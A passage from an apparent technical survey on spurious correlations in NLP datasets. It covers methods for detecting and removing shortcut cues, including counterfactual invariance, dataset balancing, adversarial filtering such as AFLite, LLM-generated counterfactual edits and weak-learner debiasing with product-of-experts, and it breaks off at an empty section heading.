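In the skewed set, "pizza" predicts a positive review better than the other two words, even though the sentiment doesn't depend on it. In the balanced set, no single word helps predict the label, but changing the verb or the adjective reverses every label. Testing each word for correlation with the label can't detect this dependence, and finding a correlation doesn't prove that the label depends on the word.

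### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner and colleagues, who proposed the competency assumption, claim that in language understanding "all simple correlations between input features and output labels are spurious". But the toy grammar shows that two equally accurate correlations can differ in whether they hold for a different population. On the skewed reviews, a classifier that looks only at the subject and one that looks only at the adjective both score 80%. If both are then used in a city that prefers sushi, where α is −0.6 but people phrase their reviews the same way, the subject classifier falls to 20%, while the adjective classifier still scores 80%.

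Eisenstein points out that it's easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. He also thinks that Gardner and colleagues blame annotators' biases too much, since "delicious" can appear more often in praise even when reviewers aren't biased. In a larger grammar, more probabilities would have to balance exactly for every word to be uninformative, so this would almost never happen in real text.

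Joshi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by analyzing features in terms of necessity and sufficiency. If a word does not affect the label in any context, the label should be equally common with and without it once other influences are removed. This need not hold for a word like "not", which does affect the label.

The claim is more defensible as a standard for test data. On the balanced reviews, the subject classifier and the adjective classifier both score 50%, and only a model that combines the verb with the adjective can do better. Such a test is useful even though real reviews aren't balanced this way.

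The claim is harder to defend as a standard for training data, because removing every correlation also removes the useful knowledge that "delicious" is usually praise. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that predict the label but shouldn't affect it. The z-test can identify candidates, but someone who understands the task has to decide which of them shouldn't affect the label.

Even that doesn't settle every case. Researchers have worried much more about negation than about adjectives, but in the toy grammar "isn't" and "delicious" both affect the sentiment and can correlate with it. Eisenstein concludes that singling out negation as the special problem needs a separate argument.

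### Training a model to ignore a feature

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the idea of an irrelevant feature into a training requirement. Let Z be something that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as a movie's genre, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

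f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in a review, for example, shouldn't change the predicted star rating.

Ordinary datasets rarely contain both versions of a text, so nobody can check this directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived weaker conditions that ordinary data can test, and penalized the model during training for violating them. The right condition depends on how the data came about:

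- If the label shaped the text, as when SNLI's workers wrote sentences to fit a label, the model's predictions should have the same distribution for every value of Z *within each label*.
- If the text shaped the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a common cause links Z to the label, the predictions should have the same distribution for every value of Z *overall*.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned BERT to predict the scores of clothing reviews after altering common words such as "the" to carry an artificial signal. With the within-label penalty, which was the right one here, reversing the signal changed only 1.4% of the predicted labels. The best result with the overall penalty was 2.8%, with a large loss of accuracy. On another set of reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore.

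They also tried both penalties on MNLI, with Z as the presence of a negation word. The within-label penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst, and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The overall penalty didn't help.

Joshi and colleagues object that a model shouldn't be invariant to negation, because the correct label depends on it. That is a good objection to the strict definition, but the within-label penalty requires less. A model that always gave the correct label would satisfy it, since it would label every contradiction as a contradiction, with or without "not". It would still violate the overall condition, because negation is more common in MNLI's contradictions than in its other pairs.

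Either way, someone has to choose Z before training, so the method can't find an unknown bias.

### Sorting spurious words from genuine ones

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tried to automate part of this judgment. They trained a simple classifier on sentences and took the words that influenced it most. For each word, they looked for sentences with a different word in a similar context and compared the labels. For example, "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive review, and its closest match, with "rare" instead of "refreshing", comes from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" affects the sentiment. A phrase about the direction of Spielberg matched one about the direction of "kevin", and both were positive, so the name "Spielberg" probably has no effect on the sentiment.

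Two people labelled a few hundred words as spurious or genuine. Wang and Culotta then trained a second classifier to predict these labels from the matches. They measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine word. Guessing would give 0.5. AUC ranged from 0.66 on Kindle book reviews to 0.82 on toxic Wikipedia comments. When they trained the classifier on words from another dataset for the same task, its AUC was between 0.70 and 0.74.

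Removing the words that looked most spurious improved sentiment classification where those words were misleading, by up to 20 points of AUC on movie reviews and 30 on Kindle reviews. But it lowered AUC by about 20 points where the words had pointed to the right answer.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, used a stricter rule that needs no labelled words. It counts a word as genuine only if a nearly identical context with another word has the opposite label. Human annotators judged 19 of the 23 words it selected from Kindle reviews to be genuine (83%), and 27 of the 32 from movie reviews (84%). But the rule misses many genuine words. On the Kindle data, the annotators found 76 among the classifier's most influential words.

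In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), Wang, Yang and colleagues looked for spurious words by comparing datasets. They used BERT's attention scores, which indicate how much weight the model gives each word, to find words that were important in one dataset but not in another. They then replaced each of these words with synonyms and kept the words whose replacement changed the model's accuracy most. Human annotators agreed that 32% of the top 50 words were spurious in one set of movie reviews, 56% in restaurant reviews and 100% in kitchen-product reviews, where many were brand names such as "Cuisinart".

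This comparison can miss a bias that both datasets share. For example, the word "no" would be important in both SNLI and MNLI, so it could look like real evidence.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that spurious correlations make unrelated words cluster together in a model's representations, and they based a detection measure on this clustering.

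A newer method can find patterns more complicated than single words. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read training examples without their labels and propose patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. Then they had a language model edit examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and measured whether the classifier became less confident in the label associated with the pattern. They checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 left the correct label unchanged.

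Requiring edits to preserve the label also makes it possible to test necessary features. Deleting "not" often changes the right answer, so a changed prediction doesn't show that the model relied on the word itself. If an edit removes "not" but keeps the contradiction, a large drop in confidence suggests that the model was relying on the wording.

On MNLI, the method selected ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It made the odds of its label about ten times higher, but neither model relied on it.

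Ravuru and Srivastava also tested 13 patterns of sentiment words in two sets of movie reviews and found that, by their measure, BERT relied on none of them. They consider this the correct result, because sentiment words are what the task is about. The result doesn't show that BERT ignores names such as "Spielberg". They also ran this test with only one model and one training run.

On a dataset of toxic comments, *UNMASK* found patterns covering six of the eight identity groups that the dataset's creators had labelled, without using those labels. The top ten words by pointwise mutual information (PMI) were all insults, which are real evidence of toxicity. Retraining BERT's final layer on data balanced by the *UNMASK* patterns raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 71.8%, while balancing by the PMI words raised it to 64.8%. With a different debiasing method, the PMI words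 did better, reaching 69.3% compared with 66.0% for the *UNMASK* patterns.

The method can't find a bias in topic or style that can't be expressed as a short program. It also discards patterns whose correlation with a label falls below a minimum strength, so Ravuru and Srivastava would probably never test the model on a weak cue such as "the man". When several patterns occur in the same example, the edits remove them together, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of each one.

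## Can balancing or editing the data remove subtle biases?

The most direct way to deal with a cue is to add, delete or edit examples until the cue appears equally often with each label. This can weaken even a bias that nobody has identified, but it tends to leave complex cues in place, and edits can introduce new ones.

### Too little balance and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) use two toy datasets in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* to argue against balancing as a general remedy. One is a training set of four very short reviews.

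| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Suppose a dataset has two positive reviews, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "not good" and "very bad". Each word appears once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so no single word predicts the label. A model can classify all four correctly by learning how "not" changes meaning, but it can also memorize the four word pairs. A model that memorized them would label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it could only guess the label of "good" alone.

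Also balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but it can remove what the model is supposed to learn. The other toy dataset is based on the XOR function ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Input | Correct answer | Answer on the copy that balances the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither input alone predicts the answer, so all the information is in the pair. Balancing the pairs would mean adding a copy of every pair with the opposite answer, which would leave nothing to learn. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text has the same effect in any dataset.

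Real texts are longer than two words, so many degrees of balance lie between these extremes. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any of them removes all the spurious correlations while keeping the task learnable. Even balancing every pair of words would be impractical. SNLI's 28,000 words form about 392 million possible pairs, and most of those that occur at all are probably too rare to balance, since a pair that occurs once can have only one label.

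### Default meanings

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that a model should keep many of these correlations. Someone who asked in 2022 who the president of the U.S. was, without giving any context, would have expected the answer "Joe Biden". In a conversation about 2019, the answer was Donald Trump, and in one about the first season of *The West Wing*, it was Josiah Bartlet. Because the default answer is wrong in some contexts, a strict definition would make it a spurious correlation. But people leave most context unstated, and a reader without defaults would often be unable to understand them. Common sense also relies on defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift, which is usually true even if they sometimes dislike what they get.

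Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that a model needs defaults, such as linking "president" to "Biden", because texts often don't mention the year. This is their reply to the objection that a balanced dataset could remove the general link but keep the one that holds for 2022. They accept that defaults can mislead (many people think Istanbul is the capital of Turkey), and they make an exception for social biases, such as linking a profession to a gender.

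Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument is a good one against removing every correlation, but a weaker one against removing artifacts. They include the link between "cat" and contradiction among the default meanings that balancing removes, but that link comes from a habit of SNLI's writers, and readers don't need it. A model may also learn during pretraining who is president, in which case balancing the fine-tuning data wouldn't necessarily erase the fact.

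Sometimes a model shouldn't use a default. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the movie, but the classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for estimating each word's influence all ranked "great" or "surprise" in the top three. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest letting models abstain or ask for more information in such cases, though they note that one example doesn't show how common the problem is.

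### Adversarial filtering

Balancing words or pairs requires a list of features. Adversarial filtering instead uses a model to find the examples that are too easy. It comes from *SWAG* (2018), a dataset in which a model reads a video caption and picks what happens next from four endings. The correct ending is the real next caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The procedure has five steps:

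1. The language model writes many candidate wrong endings for each caption.
2. The researchers split the examples at random and train classifiers on one part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the other part, they replace the generated endings that the classifiers recognize easily with other candidates.
4. They repeat this with new splits until the classifiers' accuracy stops falling.
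5. People remove any generated endings that seem realistic, since these could also be correct.

*SWAG* claims only to reduce artifacts that "a committee of strong baseline models" can easily detect. This seemed to be enough when the best model scored 59% and people scored 88%, but BERT later scored 86.7%.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*. Without seeing the caption, BERT still chose the right ending 74.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%. BERT had evidently learned to recognize machine-written text, largely from word choices that the shallow classifiers used for filtering had missed.

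Zellers and colleagues then repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier. With endings from *SWAG*'s language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, apparently because it could recognize too many of them as machine-written. With endings from GPT, a better language model, its accuracy fell below 30%. The result therefore depends on both the model that generates the endings and the model that filters them.

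Their new dataset, HellaSwag, used both of the stronger models. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on it, compared with 95.6% for people. Schwartz and Stanovsky report that a later model reached 93%. They see this as part of an arms race in which stronger models find ever smaller correlations, though the score alone doesn't prove that.

### AFLite

AFLite is a version of adversarial filtering that takes less computation. It deletes examples instead of rewriting them, so it also works on existing datasets. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a dataset of problems about which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

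They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 problems, which they then discarded. They used this model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 problems into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. They trained 64 linear classifiers on these embeddings, each on a different random set of 10,000 problems, and had each classifier predict the answers to the rest. A problem's score was the share of predictions for that problem that were correct. They deleted the 500 problems with the highest scores, provided the scores were at least 0.75, and started again with new classifiers. They stopped when fewer than 500 problems qualified, with 12,282 left.

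AFLite found patterns that a list of words would miss. In one deleted problem, a monkey loves playing with the balls but ignores the blocks "because he found them exciting". In the paired problem, the last word is "dull". No single word reveals what "them" refers to, but a model can match the positive word with the thing the monkey loved and the negative word with the thing it ignored.

Sakaguchi and colleagues compared AFLite with filtering by pointwise mutual information (PMI). They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far apart problems with different answers lay in RoBERTa's embeddings. PMI filtering lowered the divergence only from 2.53 to 2.42, while AFLite lowered it to 0.12. Some of AFLite's reduction was inevitable, because it had used the same embeddings to decide what to delete. It is also debatable whether the monkey pattern is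 an artifact, since it is common sense that animals like what they find exciting, and Schwartz and Stanovsky want models to keep defaults of this kind.

### Why the filtering model matters

AFLite can remove only what its classifiers can predict from the chosen embeddings. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) showed how much the choice of embeddings matters by filtering SNLI with three different models. The table gives RoBERTa's percentage correct on each version, with RoBERTa retrained each time.

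| Filtering model | Training examples left | RoBERTa, both sentences | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550,000 | 92.6 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
| ESIM with GloVe (older, weaker) | 138,000 | 78.9 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 109,000 | 71.4 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

The smaller training sets explain little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 randomly chosen examples. Even the strictest filter left some clues to the label in the hypotheses. The hypothesis-only classifier still scored 48.5%, whereas guessing would score about 33% if the three labels were still about equally common.

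AFLite also can't distinguish pairs that a classifier gets right by using an artifact from pairs that are easy because RoBERTa's embedding captures their meaning, so it deletes both. People's accuracy also fell by 10 points after filtering, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy examples. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that in the extreme case, where the filtering model could use every signal in the data, only examples without any signal would remain.

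Filtering can still reduce biases that nobody specified in advance. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the 182,000 SNLI examples that remained after AFLite filtering, then tested it on the non-entailed pairs in HANS, the challenge set for word overlap. On pairs that test the general overlap shortcut, it scored 94.1%, compared with 88.4% after training on all of SNLI and 56.6% after training on a random sample of the same size. On pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, the scores were 46.3%, 28.2% and 19.6% respectively. AFLite was given no information about overlap, so these results are good evidence that it can reduce an unspecified bias, although 46.3% is still below chance.

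Gardner and colleagues found a similar benefit with Dataset Cartography, a method that tracks a model's confidence in the correct label of each example during training. Examples are "ambiguous" if this confidence fluctuates a lot. They took the ambiguous examples in SNLI, balanced their labels and ran the z-test. Far fewer words exceeded the threshold than in a random SNLI sample of the same size, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Both weak and strong cues became rarer, but the test covered only single words.

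### When edits remove a bias

Deleting a whole example because of one word is wasteful, and for a word like "nobody" it could remove nearly every occurrence. The alternative is a local edit, in which someone changes an example slightly and labels the new version. Gardner and colleagues worked out when such edits remove a word's correlation with the label. Their result uses three probabilities:

- *r* is the strength of the original writers' preference, as in their model of biased data collection.
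- *e* is the probability that an edit adds the word where it was missing or removes it where it was present.
- *s*, the edit sensitivity, is the probability that the label changes, given that the word is in the edited text.

For two labels, and assuming that these quantities and the words themselves are all independent, the edited examples are unbiased with respect to the word if and only if

*r* = 0, or *e* = 1, or *s* = 1/2.

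If *r* is 0, there was no bias to remove. An *e* of 1 would mean adding every missing word to every text, which is impossible in practice. The only useful option is to change the label half the time.

To see why, suppose that 90% of the examples containing a word are positive and that the edits leave the word in place. The positive share afterwards is

0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.1*s*.

This is 90% if the label never changes, 50% if it changes half the time and 10% if it always changes, so editors who always flip the label would reverse the word's bias.

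Gardner and colleagues checked this on existing edits of two datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median edit sensitivity across words was 0.429. Many words in the original questions were skewed toward one answer, but almost none exceeded the test's threshold in the edited questions. In IMDb, a set of movie reviews, every edit changed the label, so the median was 1.00. The edited reviews had about as many skewed words as the originals.

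This fits the proposition, but two datasets are weak evidence, and they differ in other ways. Gardner and colleagues also say that human edits can't realistically meet the independence assumptions. For example, if editors usually turned a "yes" question into a "no" question by adding "never", that word would become a new cue even if half of all edits left the label unchanged. The researchers therefore treat the result as a guideline and recommend monitoring both edit sensitivity and word statistics during editing.

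### Edits written by language models

Language models can now produce such edits cheaply. Román Jaimes took SNLI examples whose hypotheses contained phrases that strongly predict the label, and had GPT-5-mini rewrite each premise so that the same hypothesis got a different label. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it changed a premise about two boys on a trampoline to put them indoors. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had to approve each rewrite.

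Every rewrite changes the label, but Román Jaimes keeps the original alongside it, so the opposite biases cancel out. In his validation pairs, "nobody is" was paired with the contradiction label half the time instead of always, but the other half were entailments, so the phrase still ruled out neutral.

He then fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small on these pairs mixed with ordinary SNLI examples. The model labeled both versions correctly in 81.0% of validation pairs, up from 63.5%, and its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell by only one point.

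Román Jaimes checked the targeted phrases and ran a hypothesis-only classifier, which scored 49.3%. But the two versions of each example have the same hypothesis and different labels, so this classifier can get at most one of them right and can't score above 50%. Any new artifacts would be in the rewritten premises, and he reports no premise-only test or search for new cues there. If GPT-5-mini's style is recognizable, a model could follow the old cue for human captions and reverse it for rewritten ones. The shortcut would work for every pair that switches between entailment and contradiction. The validation pairs came from the same process, so the 81.0% result on them doesn't rule out this shortcut.

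Checking that the labels are correct doesn't solve this problem. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each of their datasets, they agreed with 94.3% of the labels on GPT-4's hypotheses and 92.7% of those in SNLI. But classifiers could still predict the label from the hypothesis alone far more often for GPT-4's hypotheses than for SNLI's. Using several language models may not help much either, because classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did well on the other models' hypotheses.

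Other recent work acknowledges the risk and tries to limit it. *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026) warns that a model may select rewrites that are easy for it to classify. Selecting rewrites by perplexity instead, a measure of how predictable a text is, gave similar results, but the paper says neither method replaces human validation. *CoBA* (2025), which edits text to counter several biases at once, notes that giving some examples more weight can also introduce new biases.

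*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) concerns reward models, which score answers in order to train other models. A language model rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one relevant quality, but the rewrite may accidentally change irrelevant features too. As a precaution, the researchers add pairs labeled as ties to teach the reward model to ignore those features. These pairs do not test whether the rewrites introduced new cues.

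Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use edited text when the classifier makes predictions instead of adding it to the training data. When a classifier predicts someone's occupation from a biography, for example, a language model writes versions of the biography with different genders, and the method takes a weighted average of the classifier's predictions across them. If the weights are suitable and the edits change only gender, the average doesn't depend on the gender in the original.

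Matton and colleagues include a partial check of that condition for the version of their method that weights each edit by its probability under the language model. If one gender almost always gets most of the weight, the edits may differ in length or fluency, so the method switches to equal weights. They note that the weights can be wrong without showing this pattern. The method also requires someone to name the shortcut and list its possible values, so it can't correct an unknown bias.

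## Can a weak model find biases that nobody has named?

Editing a dataset to remove a shortcut usually requires someone to name the shortcut first. In 2020, Utama and colleagues and Sanh and colleagues separately proposed a method that avoids this requirement. They train a deliberately poor model, called a weak learner or shallow model, on the dataset and assume that it gets examples right mostly by using simple cues. They then train the main model with more weight on the other examples. Earlier debiasing methods also used a poor model, but researchers had to design it around a known bias, for instance by training it only on the hypotheses.

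The idea assumes that models learn simple cues before they learn the task, and that small models learn little else. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, argue for this assumption using questions about pictures. To answer well, a model must pay at least some attention to the question, the picture and how the two relate. If a model too simple to do this still answers correctly, it is probably using a bias.

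They admit that some biases may be complex, but they expect these to cause fewer problems because models are less prone to learn them. That depends on the model, since a stronger one can learn more complex patterns.

### Two ways to make a model weak

Utama and colleagues weaken their learner by limiting its data. They take BERT-base, the same model they want to debias, and fine-tune it on only 2,000 random examples from MNLI for three epochs (passes through the data). They chose these numbers without looking at any challenge set. They wanted a model that was right on 60–70% of the remaining training examples and gave its chosen label a probability above 0.9 more than 90% of the time. Without such high probabilities, the model's predictions don't separate suspect examples from the rest. When they tried 5,000 examples and one epoch, most of the probabilities were around 0.4, barely above the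 one third expected from guessing.

Sanh and colleagues limit the model. They fine-tune TinyBERT, which has only 4 million parameters, on the whole training set.

The two weak learners should miss different biases. In SNLI, 38% of hypotheses containing "the man" are labeled contradiction, about 5 points more than chance. A random sample of 2,000 hypotheses would contain the phrase roughly 116 times, and with so few occurrences, chance typically shifts the share by about 4 points. A model trained on only 2,000 examples can therefore hardly learn such a weak cue. TinyBERT is trained on every example and could learn it, but may be too small to learn a complex cue.

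### Planted cues

Both groups tested the premise by planting a cue in MNLI. Utama and colleagues added a digit to the start of the hypothesis in 30% of the training examples, with 0 standing for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. The digit matched the correct label in 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of these examples, depending on the experiment. They fine-tuned BERT on the whole dataset and tested it repeatedly during training on two test sets, one where the digit was always right and one where it was always wrong.

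Within the first 10,000 training steps, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on examples where the digit was right and fell to almost 0% on those where it was wrong. This happened at all four percentages, most clearly at the higher ones. BERT learned to use the digit long before it learned much about inference.

Sanh and colleagues planted a similar digit in 20,000 training examples. When the digit indicated the correct label 90% of the time, TinyBERT scored 0% on the test data. The test digits probably always indicated a wrong label. Sanh and colleagues describe them as random, but a model that followed random digits would score about 33%. When the digit was right in at least 60% of training examples, a BERT model trained against TinyBERT's predictions kept more of its accuracy than an ordinary BERT model. As that share approached 100%, the debiased model's accuracy fell too, because the digit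 was wrong in hardly any training examples.

These experiments are good evidence that a weak learner can find strong, simple cues, but they don't show that it would find weak or complex ones. A digit that always appears in the same place and matches the correct label 60% of the time is much easier to learn than a phrase like "the man".

### Training against the weak learner

Utama and colleagues combined their weak learner with three existing debiasing methods. All three use the probabilities the weak learner assigns to the labels and leave the weak learner unchanged while the main model trains.

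Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the weak learner assigns to the correct label. An example that the weak learner gets right with 98% confidence therefore has 2% of its normal weight.

A product of experts (PoE) multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Training improves this combined prediction but updates only the main model, which makes predictions on its own at test time.

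Sanh and colleagues show the effect with two labels. Let *m* and *w* be the scores that the main model and the weak learner give to the positive label, where 0 means undecided and a higher score means more confidence. For an example whose correct label is positive, the loss is

L = −(*m* + *w*) + log(1 + exp(*m* + *w*)).

Its slope with respect to *m* is

σ(*m* + *w*) − 1, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)).

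The table gives the slope when the main model is still undecided (*m* = 0). A negative slope means training pushes *m* up, and a slope further from zero means it pushes harder.

| Weak learner | *w* | Ordinary training | Reweighting | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4 | −0.50 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Undecided | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Confident and wrong | −4 | −0.50 | −0.49 | −0.98 |

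Under PoE, an example that the weak learner confidently gets wrong pushes the main model about 55 times as hard as one it confidently gets right. The push also lasts longer. If *w* is −4 and the main model has reached *m* = 4, the slope is still −0.5, compared with −0.02 in ordinary training.

Confidence regularization keeps each example's weight but changes its training target. It first trains a copy of the main model in the ordinary way, as a teacher. The main model then learns to match the teacher's probabilities instead of the labels, but the method first makes those probabilities less certain on examples that the weak learner got right with high confidence. This should make the main model less confident on examples that a simple cue could solve.

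Reweighting and PoE waste much of the training data, because the weak learner also gets many good examples right. Utama and colleagues therefore added annealing, which gradually reduces the weak learner's influence. It raises each of the weak learner's probabilities to a power α and rescales them, with α falling from 1 to 0.8 during training. When α is 0.8, probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% become about 83%, 8% and 8%. If α reached 0, they would all be equal and training would be ordinary.

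Utama and colleagues found that debiasing helped less on a paraphrase test as they lowered the final value of α, and didn't help at all when it reached 0. BERT evidently still learns a shortcut if the easy examples regain their weight late in training. Sanh and colleagues use a simpler compromise, adding the ordinary loss to the PoE loss with a weight of 0.3.

### How debiasing can overshoot

The formula also shows what happens if the weak learner is too confident. Suppose 90% of the examples with some cue are positive and neither model can tell them apart. The combined prediction is best when *m* + *w* equals log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the weak learner's score is exactly 2.2, the best *m* is 0, so the main model learns to ignore the cue.

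But if the weak learner's score is 4, the best *m* is −1.8. Used alone, the main model would give these examples a 14% chance of being positive, so it has learned to treat the cue as evidence for the opposite label. Reweighting can overshoot in the same way, since 90 positive examples with a weight of 0.02 count for less than 10 negative ones with a weight of 0.98. Utama and colleagues want a very confident weak learner because it flags examples more clearly, but that confidence also makes overshooting more likely.

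### What the weak learner flags

To find out what TinyBERT had learned from MNLI, Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 training examples that it had confidently got wrong. It predicted contradiction for 46% of them and entailment for 51%. In 43% of the 1,000, it predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation, as in "Nothing can explain the stunning logical inconsistencies in this book", which the premise entails. In another 43%, it predicted entailment and the premise and hypothesis had at least five words in common.

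TinyBERT had therefore learned the two best-known biases in NLI, negation and word overlap, without anyone specifying them. The overlap figure is a little hard to judge because long sentences often share five words anyway. The two biases leave about 14% of the errors unexplained, and an unnamed bias would be found among those. Sanh and colleagues' remark about "dull" and "boring" came from the same reading of the errors.

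Some of the weak model's confident errors are correct predictions on wrongly labeled examples. Sanh and colleagues compared their flagged examples with the regions found by Dataset Cartography. The confident errors fell mostly in the "hard-to-learn" region, which contains many wrong labels. PoE pushes the main model hardest on these examples, so it may also train that model to fit wrong labels.

Utama and colleagues trained ten weak learners on different samples of 2,000 examples. Nine gave similar results, so their behavior did not depend heavily on which examples they got. The other failed and guessed at random, which is easy to notice. The nine were right on 79–85% of the examples that a simple overlap model could solve and 56–59% of the rest. They were also right on 72–77% of the examples that a hypothesis-only model could solve and 48–50% of the rest. This suggests that they used more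 than one kind of cue, although the easy examples may also have been easier in other ways.

### Effects on BERT

These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from 2020 and the main model was BERT-base, which is tiny by current standards. The table shows Sanh and colleagues' percentages, averaged over six runs, on MNLI, its hard subset and HANS, the challenge set for word overlap.

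| Training of BERT-base | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| PoE | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
| PoE plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 |

PoE raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs by about 30 points (24 in the paper's text, 30 in its table) but lowered it on the entailed pairs by 17 points. HANS has equal numbers of both, so overall accuracy rose only from about 62% to 69%. Some of the improvement on non-entailed pairs came from answering "entailment" less often, as overshooting would cause. Accuracy on the hard subset barely changed, even though many of TinyBERT's confident errors involved negation in the hypothesis.

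Utama and colleagues got similar results on HANS. Ordinary BERT scored 61.5% overall, and versions debiased with a weak model scored between 66.8% and 69.7%. Versions debiased with a hand-built model of word overlap scored between 67.9% and 69.2%. Knowing the bias in advance gave almost no advantage, even though HANS was designed to test for that bias. This is the best evidence for weak learners from these experiments.

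The drop in performance was larger on Quora Question Pairs, where a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. Duplicates usually share many words. The challenge set, PAWS, has pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the fraction of cases a model finds with the fraction of its reported cases that are correct.

| Training of BERT-base | Quora, duplicates | Quora, others | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, others |
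|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.9 | 92.9 | 48.7 | 17.6 |
| PoE, hand-built overlap model | 84.3 | 91.4 | 50.3 | 61.2 |
| PoE, weak learner | 77.4 | 87.7 | 44.1 | 69.4 |
| PoE, weak learner and annealing | 80.7 | 89.3 | 47.4 | 59.8 |

Using the weak learner with PoE gave the best score on PAWS non-duplicates, but it lowered the score on PAWS duplicates and cut the score on Quora duplicates by more than 10 points. The task is easy enough for the weak learner to learn from 500 examples, so it had probably learned some real evidence of duplication along with the overlap shortcut, and PoE pushed the main model away from both. Confidence regularization didn't lower the score on PAWS duplicates, which was 49.2, but it raised the score on PAWS non-duplicates only to 33.1.

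### Datasets with other biases

HANS and PAWS both test for word overlap, so a model could do better on them by relying on some other bias instead. Utama and colleagues therefore tested their MNLI models on four other NLI datasets, whose biases probably differ from MNLI's. The table gives the change in accuracy from confidence regularization, in percentage points.

| Test dataset | Ordinary BERT | Hand-built overlap model | Weak learner | Weak learner and annealing |
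|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2% | +1.2 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| RTE | 63.6% | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 58.6% | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| SciTail | 65.4% | +1.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

The weak learner helped on all four, while the overlap model made two of them worse. That fits the idea that a weak learner covers several biases at once, but three of its four gains are half a point or less.

Sanh and colleagues ran a similar test with BERT trained on SNLI and got mixed results. PoE raised accuracy on SciTail from 69.7% to 74.1% and on a dataset about the roles of people and things in a sentence from 58.3% to 62.8%. But it lowered accuracy on the GLUE diagnostic set from 55.3% to 49.3% and on SNLI's own hard subset from 81.2% to 78.1%. The last result is especially awkward because models that don't rely on the hypothesis alone are supposed to do better on the hard subset. Adding the ordinary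 loss raised that score to 82.0%.

Sanh and colleagues also tested question answering, in which a model searches a passage for the answer to a question. The challenge set adds a misleading sentence to each passage. PoE alone raised BERT's F1 score on the challenge set only from 54.0 to 54.9, and lowered it by 5.6 points on the ordinary test. Combining PoE with the ordinary loss gave better scores on both, including 56.8 on the challenge set. They suspect that the weak learner had picked up some useful information, and that removing all of it did harm.

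### How weak is weak enough?

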